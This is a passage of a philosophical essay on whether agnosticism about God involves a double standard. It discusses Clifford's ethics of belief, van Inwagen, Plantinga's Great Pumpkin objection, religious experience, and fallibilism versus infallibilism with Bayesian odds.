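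Another philosopher, Huw Price, objected that this is too lenient. He imagined people who have always believed in Ralph, the Great One, and then meet someone who believes in Stella instead. Price thought that having believed in Ralph for so long gave them no reason to continue. Oppy replies that Ralph's followers need only some account of how the other side went wrong, even if Stella's followers would find it question-begging. The worry is that Stella's followers can do the same, so both groups may carry on for ever without learning anything from each other.

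Weak agnosticism applies this tolerance to religion. It allows Ruth to suspend judgement, her religious neighbour to go on believing and her atheist critic to go on disbelieving. Oppy considers the objection that the weak agnostic is inconsistent because she leaves questions about the origin of the universe open but has definite opinions about its age and the external world. He answers that no principle of good reasoning requires a person to have an opinion about everything.

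That is true, but Ruth's critics are asking only why her reason for suspending judgement about God does not apply to Santa Claus. Under Harman's principle, if the comparison with Santa Claus convinces her that lack of proof is a bad reason for withholding judgement, she should stop relying on it. She can remain agnostic if she has a better reason, for example that she has looked at the various accounts of the universe's origin and cannot decide between them.

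Oppy was not entirely sure he was an agnostic. He wrote that "fallibilist atheism" might be a better name for his position, meaning that he would rule out the various creators while admitting he could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes him as an atheist.

### Awe, suffering and hippogriffs

In *Default Agnosticism*, Jonbäck defends agnosticism about the omni-God by a different method. He follows Plantinga in starting from examples of beliefs that seem reasonable, rather than proposing a rule and then checking what it implies about hippogriffs. When something looks red to you, you can reasonably believe that something red is in front of you without an argument. Plantinga thinks that a Christian who looks at beautiful mountains and finds herself believing that God made them may be in a similar position. Jonbäck adds that an atheist who encounters horrific suffering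 may believe, just as directly, that it is pointless. An omni-God would not allow pointless suffering, so if the atheist is right, there is no such God.

Some people both feel awe at the night sky, which inclines them to believe in God, and are aware of terrible suffering, which inclines them to disbelieve. Jonbäck argues that if they cannot tell which inclination reflects how things are, they may reasonably suspend judgement. He thinks they even have a certain advantage, because they do not have to explain either inclination away. Believers need to explain why so many people do not share their belief, as Plantinga does by appealing to the effects of sin. Atheists need to explain why so many people do believe, perhaps with Freud's theory that believers want a father figure.

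This does not commit her to being undecided about hippogriffs, because she feels no inclination to believe in them. Jonbäck accepts that someone who felt inclined both to believe and to disbelieve in hippogriffs could use the same defence, which is one version of what philosophers call the Great Pumpkin objection.

Draper argues that the omni-God is improbable before we consider any evidence, partly because the idea is so specific. Jonbäck finds this argument convincing, and therefore concedes that people who feel no inclination to believe or disbelieve should start by disbelieving in the omni-God. This is a large concession, because his defence then covers only people who feel both inclinations.

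This believably describes how some agnostics feel, but it is less clear that feeling this way makes them reasonable. A nervous airline passenger may feel sure that the plane is about to crash while knowing that flying is very safe. She should not be undecided about whether it will crash, because she knows her fear is a poor guide. Jonbäck can accept this, since he defends only people who have no such reason to discount one of their inclinations.

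Some children, however, are pulled both ways about Santa Claus. A six-year-old may notice that presents appear overnight but also that reindeer cannot fly. She may be reasonable to stay undecided until she finds out that her parents leave the presents. After that, she might still feel a pull towards believing in Santa Claus every December, but it would no longer be a reason to keep an open mind. Atheists who agree with Russell that people take God seriously because of what they learned as children will say that adults ought to discount their religious inclinations in the same way. Ruth needs to answer this objection before she can rely on her own inclinations.

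The two inclinations may not conflict. Awe at the night sky might suggest that somebody made it, and suffering might suggest that whoever made it is not perfectly good. A person could respect both inclinations by disbelieving in the omni-God and suspending judgement about whether some other creator exists.

There is also a difficulty about the starting odds. Suppose that the odds of the omni-God's existence start at 1 to 19, which is a probability of 5%. Suppose too that awe counts in favour of this God by a factor of 4, and that suffering counts against by the same factor:

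1/19 × 4 × 1/4 = 1/19

Awe and suffering cancel out, so the probability stays at 5%. To raise it to 50%, awe would have to count nineteen times as strongly in favour as suffering counts against. Equal and opposite inclinations would therefore leave a person undecided only if she was undecided to begin with.

Jonbäck would reply that he does not weigh these inclinations as evidence, just as we do not calculate odds when we see something red. But when we seem to see something improbable, we do consider what we already know. A woman who thought she saw a hippogriff in her garden, but also felt inclined to think it impossible, would be wise to check her eyesight before suspending judgement about whether hippogriffs exist. Since Jonbäck agrees that the omni-God is improbable at the outset, he needs to explain why a feeling of awe should be treated differently.

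## The believer's counter-charge that religion is held to a stricter test

While atheists who accuse Ruth of a double standard think she is too lenient with God, some religious philosophers think she is too strict. She will not believe in God without good evidence. Yet she firmly believes that the death penalty does not deter murder, even though she knows that people who have studied the subject for years disagree about it. These philosophers ask why she should suspend judgement about God if she does not do so about the death penalty. They ask the same of atheists who call belief in God unreasonable because there is too little evidence for it.

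### Clifford's principle

The best-known statement of the demand for evidence is an 1877 essay by Huxley's contemporary W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* retells its main example. A shipowner is about to sell tickets for an Atlantic crossing. He suspects his ship is unsound, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself into sincerely believing it is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had. Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

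Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He included trivial beliefs because he thought people who get used to believing things carelessly will also do so when it matters.

The American philosopher William James replied in 1896 that we may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence. He allowed this only when the evidence can't settle the question, both answers are serious possibilities for us, the matter is momentous, and we can't avoid choosing. Zamulinski (2013), in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, objects that we can always avoid choosing what to believe by saying "I just don't know". We often do have to choose what to do, but we can act on a guess without believing it, as a doctor may when she has to start a treatment before she is sure of the diagnosis. If Zamulinski is right, Ruth can suspend judgement about God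 even if she has to decide whether to bring up her children in a religion.

### Disagreement about philosophy and politics

Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, thinks critics apply Clifford's principle only to religion, and asks what would happen if people applied it consistently. Clifford himself hardly mentioned religion, and the shipowner in his example could have trusted his brother-in-law instead of Providence, yet everyone takes religion to be the target. When van Inwagen wrote the paper in the early 1990s, Clifford's essay was in nearly every anthology on the philosophy of religion and, as far as he knew, in none on the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers thought Marxism and Freudianism were absurd parodies of science, but he challenges his readers to find one who had accused Marx or Freud of breaking Clifford's principle.

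Van Inwagen then describes his own disagreement with David Lewis, whom he greatly admired. He believes we cannot have free will if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Lewis rejected this, although he knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer for it. If those arguments were sufficient evidence, why did they not convince Lewis?

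Learned and honest people also disagree in politics about whether the death penalty deters murder, and neither side expects to convince the other. The same happens in science. Stringer and Wolpoff, two leading experts on the Neanderthals, used the same fossils to support completely different accounts of human evolution. Van Inwagen does not think every disagreement is like this. He considers belief in astrology indefensible because its supporters have no comparable case.

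Clifford's principle seems to require people on both sides of these debates to suspend judgement, but few of them do. Van Inwagen knew of no philosopher who had given up every disputed philosophical opinion. He thought religion was the only subject on which very many people, or at least very many who write books, were willing to be agnostic about a lot of questions.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed, shows how widely they disagree. It counted people who leaned towards an answer together with those who accepted it:

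| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a God? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% | 14% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes: 59% | No, and we have free will: 19% | No free will: 11%; other: 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% | 16% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No: 42% | Yes: 38% | 20% |

Belief in God is a minority view among philosophers, about as common as the view that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. It would be odd to call philosophers unreasonable for holding this view of free will merely because most of their colleagues disagree, so critics need a better reason to call those who believe in God unreasonable.

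The figures do not support the remark about agnosticism, at least for philosophers. The "other" answers, which include alternative views as well as indecision, were no more common for God than for the mind or abstract objects. But this is only a rough guide, since just 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey.

### The Difference Thesis

Van Inwagen suspects that critics who single out religion are relying on an assumption they seldom state. He calls it the Difference Thesis, and it is true if either of these claims is true:

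1. Religious beliefs should meet a stricter standard than certain other beliefs, such as philosophical and political ones.
2. All these beliefs should meet the same standard, but religious beliefs typically do worse under it.

The first claim can't easily be defended on the grounds that mistakes about religion do more harm, because political mistakes can be just as harmful. Two of Zamulinski's main examples of dangerous false beliefs are Soviet officials' belief that starving peasants were saboteurs and Hitler's belief in a worldwide Jewish conspiracy. If the danger of error justifies a strict standard for religion, it justifies one for politics too.

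Against the second claim, van Inwagen presents a dilemma about what counts as evidence. The first possibility is that evidence must be public, like the photographs, instrument readings and published arguments that a court or laboratory can examine. Such evidence can support a guilty verdict or the theory that the continents move. But it does not seem to support most philosophical and political beliefs, because people who have examined it would then agree much more than they do. Religious beliefs might fail this test, but so would most philosophical and political beliefs.

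Evidence might instead include a private insight that its owner cannot communicate. Van Inwagen's best guess is that he has such an insight about free will, and that Lewis, for all his brilliance, lacked it. Some philosophical and political beliefs would then pass the test, but nobody could be confident that religious believers lack similar insights about God.

The appeal to private insight is the weakest part of the argument. Lewis could have claimed the insight for himself. When two people hold opposite views and each feels sure of seeing something the other has missed, at least one of them is wrong, so the feeling is not a reliable sign of insight. Van Inwagen admits that his guess may be mistaken and is confident only that there must be some good answer. He thinks so partly because he does not want to be unable to accept any important philosophical claim, but disliking a conclusion is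 no reason to think it false.

He argues only that most of us would find Clifford's principle awkward to live by, not that it is false. Nor does he argue that any religious belief is justified, although he believes that some are. He also leaves open whether religious beliefs go against the evidence, as many people think belief in a loving and all-powerful God does. He recommends that critics of religion set Clifford's principle aside and argue that the evidence refutes particular religious beliefs. An atheist such as McGinn, who cites suffering as a reason for denying that God exists, already does this, so the charge of a double standard does not apply to that part of his case.

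### Do believers ask for the extra attention?

Zamulinski thinks it is easy to explain why followers of Clifford criticise religion more than politics or philosophy. Many religious people openly recommend believing beyond the evidence, whereas philosophers and political thinkers usually accept that they ought to have sufficient evidence. They don't always get it, but what matters to Zamulinski is that people try.

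This explains why critics pay more attention to religion, but it does not show that other beliefs pass the test. The explanation also applies only to some believers. Fideists recommend faith without evidence, but many other religious philosophers argue that there is good evidence for God, and so are doing what they should by Zamulinski's own standard.

Plantinga complained that Scriven held theism to a standard that he did not apply to atheism. In *The New Atheism* (2010), Antony makes the same complaint about writers such as Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens. He adds that even if believers have the burden of proof in a debate, atheists still need evidence to believe reasonably that there is no God.

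Antony suggests comparing God with open questions in science rather than with goblins. Nobody has strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, yet some researchers believe they are, others believe they are not, and neither group seems ridiculous. He thinks that belief, disbelief and suspended judgement about God may all be legitimate in the same way. But he admits that these attitudes may be legitimate without being justified. In that case, a strict follower of Clifford would tell researchers with firm opinions about earthworms to suspend judgement too.

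### Suspending judgement about everything in dispute

Ruth could take that advice and suspend judgement about earthworms, the death penalty and free will. She would then be following a single rule, to suspend judgement on any question where equally careful and well-informed people disagree after considering the same evidence. She could still believe there is milk in her fridge, because anybody who doubts it can look, and deny that Santa Claus exists, because no well-informed adults argue about that. She could even disbelieve in Russell's teapot, since nobody defends it. This rule fits her verdicts about God and Santa Claus much better than a demand for strict proof does.

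Ruth would have to give up most of her political opinions, but she could still vote. Clifford allowed that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief. If Ruth thinks it slightly more likely than not that the death penalty fails to deter murder, she can vote to abolish it without believing that it fails to deter.

A more serious difficulty is that philosophers disagree about this rule too, so anyone who follows it ought to suspend judgement about whether it is correct. The rule also makes Ruth's verdicts depend on who happens to believe what. If several thousand learned people came to believe in the teapot, she would have to suspend judgement about it, even if they had no new evidence. In practice, she would probably conclude that they had made a mistake. Many atheists conclude the same about theologians, and she would need to explain why those atheists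 are wrong to do so.

### Religious experience and sense perception

Van Inwagen compares religious beliefs with other disputed beliefs. Some of his allies go further and compare them with beliefs that hardly anybody disputes.

The American philosopher William Alston compared religious experience with sense perception. Some Christians believe that God is comforting them because that is how it seems to them when they pray. Critics object that nobody can show such experiences to be reliable without relying on religious beliefs. Alston replied that sense perception has the same defect, because every test of the senses uses the senses. If Ruth doubts her eyes, she can touch the milk carton or ask a friend whether he sees it too, but touch is another sense, and she has to hear her friend's answer. Alston therefore thought it was a double standard to reject religious experience because it has no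 independent support while trusting perception, which has none either.

Perception still has advantages that religious experience lacks. Nearly everyone can perceive things, and different people's senses mostly agree. If Ruth expects the carton to feel cold, she can find out whether it does. Many people never have religious experiences, and those who do cannot check them against each other in this way. Alston answered that a source of knowledge need not be available to everybody. He also thought that if God decides when to reveal himself, we should not expect to predict when he will. These replies explain why the checks might be missing even if the experiences were genuine, but they do not provide another way to check the experiences.

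It is harder to explain why religious experiences conflict. In *Plantinga and the Great Pumpkin Revisited*, Hojjati (2025) imagines a devout Hindu who claims to have a faculty that reliably produces belief in Vishnu, much as some Christians claim to have one that produces belief in their God. If ten thermometers in the same room show ten different temperatures, at most one is right, and it would be foolish to trust one merely because it is yours. Alston saw the conflict between religions as the most serious problem for his view, though he thought a Christian could still reasonably keep trusting Christian experience.

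Ten thermometers with conflicting readings may still all show that the room is above freezing. Similarly, conflicting religious experiences might all support the existence of some divine reality, even if they cast doubt on the details of each religion. That would support broad theism more than belief in the omni-God, but it would not support even broad theism very much, because some people who have these experiences do not take them to be of a creator at all.

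### Belief in God and belief in other minds

Ruth believes that her friend is angry. She cannot observe his anger directly, but she can see his red face and hear him shouting. In an early book, *God and Other Minds*, Plantinga claimed that the best argument for believing that other people have minds is that they behave as we do. He argued that this has the same kind of weakness as the best argument for God, which is based on apparent design in nature. He concluded that if belief in other minds is rational despite this weakness, so is belief in God.

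In *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?* (1981), Plantinga argued that neither belief needs an argument. A belief is basic if a person does not base it on her other beliefs. Ruth's belief about how to spell "umbrageous" rests on her belief about what the dictionary says. Her belief that she had breakfast is basic, because she simply remembers having it. A belief is properly basic if it is reasonable to hold it without basing it on other beliefs.

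According to the modern form of classical foundationalism, the only properly basic beliefs are those that are self-evident, such as 2 + 1 = 3, and those that a person cannot be wrong about, such as her belief that she is in pain. Belief in God is neither, so it would need evidence. Plantinga objects that the theory fails its own test. It is not self-evident, we could be wrong about it, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that do pass the test. It also excludes a person's reasonable belief that she had breakfast.

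A basic belief can still have grounds. Ruth's seeming to remember breakfast justifies her belief that she ate it, unless she knows that her memory is often wrong. Plantinga thinks that guilt, danger or the beauty of nature can similarly justify a person in believing that God forgives her or can help her. Strictly speaking, these specific beliefs are the basic ones, and God's existence follows from them, just as the existence of trees follows from "I see a tree."

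The comparison with other minds is a good reply to the claim that every reasonable belief needs an argument, but it is a weaker defence of belief in God. Almost everyone who sees Ruth's friend shouting will think he is angry, whereas many people look at the night sky without forming any belief about God.

### The Great Pumpkin

If belief in God needs no argument, it may seem that no other belief does either. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin returns every Halloween to the most sincere pumpkin patch. Plantinga considers the objection that his view would let Linus call this belief properly basic too, meaning that it is rational to hold without argument.

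Plantinga answers that he can reject one definition of a properly basic belief without accepting every belief as basic. We can tell that a line of Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse is meaningless without having a definition of meaning. He thinks we should likewise start with clear examples of reasonable and unreasonable basic beliefs and work towards a definition. Christians will count belief in God as reasonable and belief in the Great Pumpkin as unreasonable. Atheists will choose different examples, but Plantinga does not think Christians have to accept them. He adds that Christians can point to a relevant difference between the two beliefs, since they may hold that God has given people a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, while there is no Great Pumpkin and no natural tendency to believe in one.

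The atheist philosopher Michael Martin replied that followers of voodoo, or any other community, could likewise declare their own beliefs basic and call Plantinga's irrational. Plantinga (2000), in *Son of Great Pumpkin?*, agrees that voodoo believers might be blameless, especially if they had always heard that voodoo was true and their priests had cleverly explained away the evidence against it. But he is asking about warrant, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. He thinks a belief has warrant only if it comes from mental faculties that are working properly and are well designed for reaching the truth. He argues that if Christianity is true, God very probably gave people such faculties for knowing about him. If voodoo is false and began as a mistake, the first believers had no warrant, and neither do those who learned it from them.

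Plantinga concedes that followers of Judaism, Islam and some other religions could probably use the same defence. The French philosopher Denis Diderot said of Pascal's wager, an argument for adopting Christian belief, that an imam could reason in just the same way. Aijaz (2023), in *The 'Diderot Objection' to Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology*, argues that this is also true of Plantinga's defence. Plantinga's concession need not trouble him much, because he does not think those religions are absurd.

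The philosopher Keith DeRose raised a harder problem. He accepted that Plantinga's defence does not work for some absurd beliefs. If the earth were flat, for example, that alone would give us no reason to expect people to know it without evidence. But the defence is in trouble if it works for even one plainly absurd belief.

Suppose Linus believes in the Great Pumpkin, and also believes that it has given him alone a special sense for receiving its messages. In these messages, it apologises every November for failing to appear and promises to try again next year. If all this were true, Linus would very probably know it, and he would expect everyone else to disbelieve him, but we would still think that something had gone wrong with him.

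Plantinga could say the difference is that God exists and the Great Pumpkin does not, but a person who is undecided about God cannot use this to tell the two cases apart. *Return of the Great Pumpkin* (2014) offers a difference that outsiders can see, because the historical and social setting of Christian belief may provide some evidence for it. Linus is alone, while Christians belong to a large and long-lasting community. However, Plantinga's point about voodoo limits how much evidence a community can add. If all its members rely on the same original source, their number adds no evidence beyond that source. Members add support to the extent that they came to believe independently of one another, but independent believers in other religions then support those religions too.

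Hojjati objects that Plantinga's account also makes disagreement too easy to dismiss, because a Christian can attribute it to the effects of sin. Atheists can dismiss Christians just as easily with Freud's theory about father figures. Neither explanation helps an undecided person without separate evidence for it.

Plantinga has shown that it is difficult to call Christian belief unreasonable while leaving open whether it is true, because if it is true, Christians may well know that it is. This is useful to believers, but it gives Ruth no reason to join them, since she does not know whether their belief is true.

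### Why everyday claims are different

The comparison with politics does not show that Ruth is unfair when she believes there is milk in the fridge but does not believe in God. Anyone who disagrees about the milk can settle the question by opening the fridge. Even philosophers seldom doubt such everyday claims. In the 2020 survey, 80% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is wrong, while only 5% favoured scepticism. Van Inwagen himself grants that public evidence can settle some questions.

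The comparison does create a problem for her belief about the death penalty. If she suspends judgement about God solely because well-informed people disagree, she ought to suspend judgement about the death penalty for the same reason. She might reply that murder statistics give her some evidence about the death penalty, whereas she has found nothing comparable about God. That would be a good reply if the statistics favoured her side, but her opponents have read the same statistics and still disagree with her.

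## Whether certainty is available, and whether disbelief needs it

Ruth might go back to her original reason and say that because she cannot be certain there is no God, she does not deny God's existence. Whether this is a good reason depends partly on what she means by "certain".

### What "certain" can mean

A person is psychologically certain of a claim when she is completely convinced of it, whether or not she has good evidence. Moon, in *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for this. Feeling certain is different from being unable to give up a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of murder, yet has terrible doubts.

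A claim is epistemically certain for a person when her evidence for it is as good as evidence can be. Philosophers often take this to mean that the evidence rules out every possibility of error, which Fred's does not. Conversely, a nervous student may have a perfect proof in front of her and still feel unsure. Moon accepts the philosopher Bob Beddor's suggestion that a claim is epistemically certain for someone if she ought to be psychologically certain of it.

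People also express certainty as a number, by giving a claim a probability of 1. René Descartes described a weaker kind of certainty, which he called moral certainty. We have it about matters we never normally doubt, even though we know we could in principle be wrong. In this sense, Ruth is certain that there is no Santa Claus.

### From uncertainty to withholding judgement

Ruth's argument might go like this:

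1. Nobody can be certain whether God exists.
2. We should neither believe nor disbelieve a claim unless we are certain whether it is true.
3. So we should withhold judgement about God.

If "certain" describes a feeling, premise 1 is false, since many believers and atheists feel certain. McGinn, for example, no longer wonders whether he is making a serious mistake about God, although he admits it is logically possible that he is wrong, as it is with almost everything he believes.

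If certainty requires evidence that excludes every possibility of error, premise 1 is much more plausible, but premise 2 would rule out nearly all everyday beliefs. Ruth can see a milk carton in her fridge, but it might be empty. She can pour herself a glass, but she might be dreaming. Her parents may have told her that they bought the Christmas presents, but they could have been covering for Santa Claus.

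If Ruth means moral certainty, premise 2 is more reasonable, because she can keep her beliefs about the milk and Santa Claus. But then she needs an argument for premise 1, since many atheists think they are morally certain that there is no God. Her argument looks convincing only if "certain" means one thing in premise 1 and something less demanding in premise 2.

Fallibilists hold that a person can know or reasonably believe something without being able to rule out error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who study knowledge are fallibilists, and they tend not to be sceptics. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on atheism gives the example that we know the sun consists largely of hydrogen and helium. If this turned out to be false, we would say we had only thought we knew it. The article argues that saying "I know" is still useful,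 just as promising is useful even though people sometimes have to break their promises.

*Inductive Fallibilism* gives a fallibilist answer to the worry that a demon is deceiving us about everything: we have a huge amount of evidence that the world is as it seems, and none that anyone has fabricated it. That isn't enough to dismiss the demon, because a competent demon would have given us exactly the same evidence. Fallibilists also need to hold that the demon was improbable to begin with.

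In the essay *Absolute Authority*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a doctor who tells a patient that it is "not absolutely certain that you're not made out of cheese". This is true but misleading, because in ordinary conversation "I'm not certain" suggests that the speaker has a particular reason for doubt. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that scientists say they are "not infinitely certain" instead. When Ruth says she is not certain that there is no God, people will likewise assume that she has some reason to think there might be one. If she does, that reason would defend her agnosticism much better than the general point that she could be wrong.

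Perhaps Ruth is objecting to what atheists say rather than what they believe. Some philosophers hold that we should assert only what is certain, because it sounds odd to say "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do". This view resembles Huxley's advice in 1889 not to claim certainty without proof. It would give Ruth a reason not to announce that there is no God, but she could still believe it. The view may also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments by John Turri in which ordinary people judged assertions by whether the speaker knew the claim, even if it was not certain.

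### The case for requiring certainty

Infallibilists think that knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error. Stewart Cohen wrote in 1988 that the acceptance of fallibilism was "virtually universal", but infallibilism has since revived, according to McGlynn's *Fallibilism*. One reason was *Elusive knowledge* (1996) by David Lewis, who disagreed with van Inwagen about free will. Lewis argued that it sounds contradictory to say that somebody knows a thing but has not eliminated every possibility of error. His example is that you do not know your lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, because it might win.

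Climenhaga's *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism* makes the most thorough case. It lists eight things that infallibilism explains better than ordinary fallibilism does. One is that knowledge seems to be a different kind of thing from a well-supported guess. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for knowledge and 0.89 were not, it would be hard to see why such a small difference mattered so much.

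Another argument for infallibilism is that people who are right by luck do not have knowledge. Suppose Ruth sees a milk carton in her fridge and concludes that there is milk. The carton is empty, but her flatmate has put a full one behind it. Ruth has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she does not seem to know that there is milk. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, fallibilists have struggled to say what is missing. An infallibilist can say that Ruth lacks knowledge because her evidence did not rule out her being wrong.

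Climenhaga also argues that we should be able to extend our knowledge by combining the things we know. Imagine that you write a carefully researched book of 1,000 independent claims and are 99% sure of each. The probability that every claim is true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If 99% is enough for knowledge, you might know every claim in the book. You could then deduce that the book contains no mistakes, and you would seem to know that too, even though you should be almost sure it contains some.

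Knowledge is also supposed to be something we can act on. Suppose you are 90% sure of a claim, and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if it is true and costs you $10 if it is false. On average you would lose ten cents:

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10 = −$0.10

You should refuse the bet, which would be strange if you knew the claim was true. A fallibilist who sets the standard for knowledge above 90% faces the same problem when the possible loss is larger.

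Infallibilism implies that we know very little. Climenhaga accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we would know only facts about our own minds and simple truths we grasp immediately. We would not know what we had for breakfast. He compares this to a trial in which your best friend is accused of murder. You would reasonably distrust a single witness, but if there were five witnesses, matching fingerprints and a confession, you would have to give up your faith in your friend. He thinks the arguments for infallibilism should likewise overcome our confidence in common sense.

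Fallibilists can resist some of this evidence. According to Moon, Jason Stanley points out that someone can say she knows Bill came to a party, then add that she is in fact certain of it, without seeming to repeat herself. She would be repeating herself if knowing already involved being certain. Fallibilists can also accept that small risks add up, so a person may know each claim in her book without knowing that all of them are true. McGlynn describes this response as fairly popular but controversial.

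Ruth does not need to settle this dispute. If infallibilism is true, atheists do not know that there is no God, but Ruth also does not know that there is no Santa Claus or that there is milk in her fridge. Infallibilism is also a claim about knowledge, so it does not by itself rule out belief. Climenhaga allows that it can be rational to act as if something is true without knowing it, for example by taking the bet if the possible loss is only $1.

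Lewis tried to be an infallibilist without giving up everyday knowledge. He held that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we may properly ignore. When Ruth's flatmate asks about the milk, they can ignore deceiving demons, so Ruth can know that there is milk. When a philosopher brings up demons, nobody can ignore them any longer, and "Ruth knows there is milk" becomes false. Beddor gives a similar account of words such as "straight". A microscopic dent might stop an antenna from counting as straight for engineers building a satellite, but not for somebody repairing a television.

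Ruth could use this to argue that we may ignore the possibility of Santa Claus but not the possibility of God. But her critics are asking what entitles her to treat the two differently. One of Lewis's rules is that we may never properly ignore a possibility that is actually true. So if God exists, atheists do not know that there is no God, as everybody would agree, but if God does not exist, the rule does not prevent them from knowing it.

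### Why a probability of 1 can never change

Writing probabilities as odds shows how much further 100% is from 99.99% than it looks:

| Confidence | Odds in favour | Expected mistakes in 10,000 such claims |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 0 | 0 |

To move from even odds to 9,999 to 1, a person needs evidence that is 9,999 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. No finite amount of evidence would take her to certainty, which is odds of 1 to 0.

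No evidence would bring her back either. Suppose an atheist is 99.99% confident that there is no God, and then sees something that is a million times more probable if there is one. Bayes' rule multiplies each side of the odds:

9,999 × 1 to 1 × 1,000,000 = 9,999 to 1,000,000

Her confidence that there is no God falls to about 1%. If she had been 100% confident, the same evidence would have made no difference:

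1 × 1 to 0 × 1,000,000 = 1 to 0

If she saw something that could not possibly happen without a God, the rule would give odds of 0 to 0, which are meaningless. Hanson, who said that a Zeus-like figure in the sky would convince him, cannot have given God a probability of 0. Yudkowsky makes the same point about believers. Suppose God came down and told a Christian that her whole religion was true except for the Virgin Birth. If she would then change her mind about it, her confidence in the Virgin Birth was less than 100%.

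The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that a probability of 1 is permanent. He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, so anything she knows has a probability of 1 for her. But she can lose knowledge, as Ruth may when she knows there is milk and her flatmate says, as a joke, that he has just finished it. There is still milk, but she no longer knows it, so it is no longer part of her evidence and its probability falls. Bayes' rule makes a probability of 1 permanent only for someone who never loses any evidence.

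In Read the Sequences' *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky proposes a test for very high confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make about one mistake. At 99.9999%, she could make a million statements with one mistake, which would take about a year of talking sixteen hours a day. He thinks a person might be 99.99% sure that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that 53 is a prime number.

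*Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* replies that anyone can check whether 53 is prime. A number below 64 that is not prime must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and 53 is not. The reply is convincing about 53 because the check is short and easy to repeat. But its author admits to being more confident because they were good at mathematics at school, which is the kind of fact we are meant to consider in Yudkowsky's test.

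In Read the Sequences' *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky goes further and suggests leaving 0 and 1 out of probability theory. This would cause serious problems, because the standard theory gives every logical truth, such as "either there is a God or there is not", a probability of 1, and requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1. Yudkowsky replies that a die might land on its edge. It could, but adding "or something else happens" to the list of outcomes makes the total 1 again. He admits that mathematicians would have to rederive some theorems.

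A more modest principle, Cromwell's rule, reserves probabilities of 1 and 0 for logical truths and falsehoods. Statisticians named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule works for most everyday claims, but it fails in some cases involving infinity. Climenhaga describes throwing an infinitely fine dart at a square board. The board has infinitely many points, so if they all had the same probability above 0, the total would be more than 1. Each point must therefore have a probability of 0, yet the dart will hit one of them. So a probability of 0 does not always mean that something is impossible. We cannot learn which point the dart hit by multiplying odds of 0, so mathematicians use a different form of Bayes' rule.

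### Is mathematics the exception?

Hanson thought strict proof was possible in mathematics but not in matters of fact. But even in mathematics, people can be wrong about whether they have a proof.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions are the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which was accepted until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem using a computer to check far more cases than a person could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a computer program checked every logical step.

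Given the axioms of mathematics, the four colour theorem could not have been false. But people who believed it in 1885 because of Kempe's flawed proof had a bad reason for their belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a certain belief is defined as one that could not have been false, then even a lucky guess about a mathematical truth counts as certain. One solution to this problem is to consider how reliable the person's method is. If her method gives the right answer 90% of the time, she should be 90% confident in its next answer, even if that answer is a necessary truth.

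The same distinction applies to calculations about the world. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that scientists at Berkeley made two major thermonuclear calculations one summer and got one wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses a person who put the odds against evolution at more than 10⁶¹ to 1. Nobody's arguments about the origin of life are that reliable. When an argument for or against God produces enormous odds, we should ask how often arguments of that kind contain a mistake.

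Gonthier's computer check makes a mistake in the four-colour proof so unlikely that it would be silly to worry about one. But our confidence still depends on the program working properly and on our having given it the right statement to prove. The check is therefore an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't justify a probability of 1.

Very simple mathematics may seem different, since it is hard to imagine being wrong that 2 + 2 = 4. Descartes thought that we cannot doubt such things while we are attending to them. The French scholar Marin Mersenne objected that an atheist can know mathematics as well as anybody else. Descartes answered that the atheist sees the truth clearly at the time, but may later wonder whether his mind goes wrong about even the simplest questions. He thought that only somebody who knows there is a God who does not deceive us can permanently escape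 this doubt. If Descartes was right, Ruth cannot be permanently certain about triangles while she is undecided about God, but few people would advise her to withhold judgement about triangles.

### If God exists necessarily

Many believers hold that if God exists, he exists necessarily, meaning that he could not have failed to exist, just as 7 could not have failed to be prime. Ruth might argue that the question of whether God exists is therefore more like a mathematical question than like the question of whether there is milk in her fridge, so it is fair to ask for a proof.

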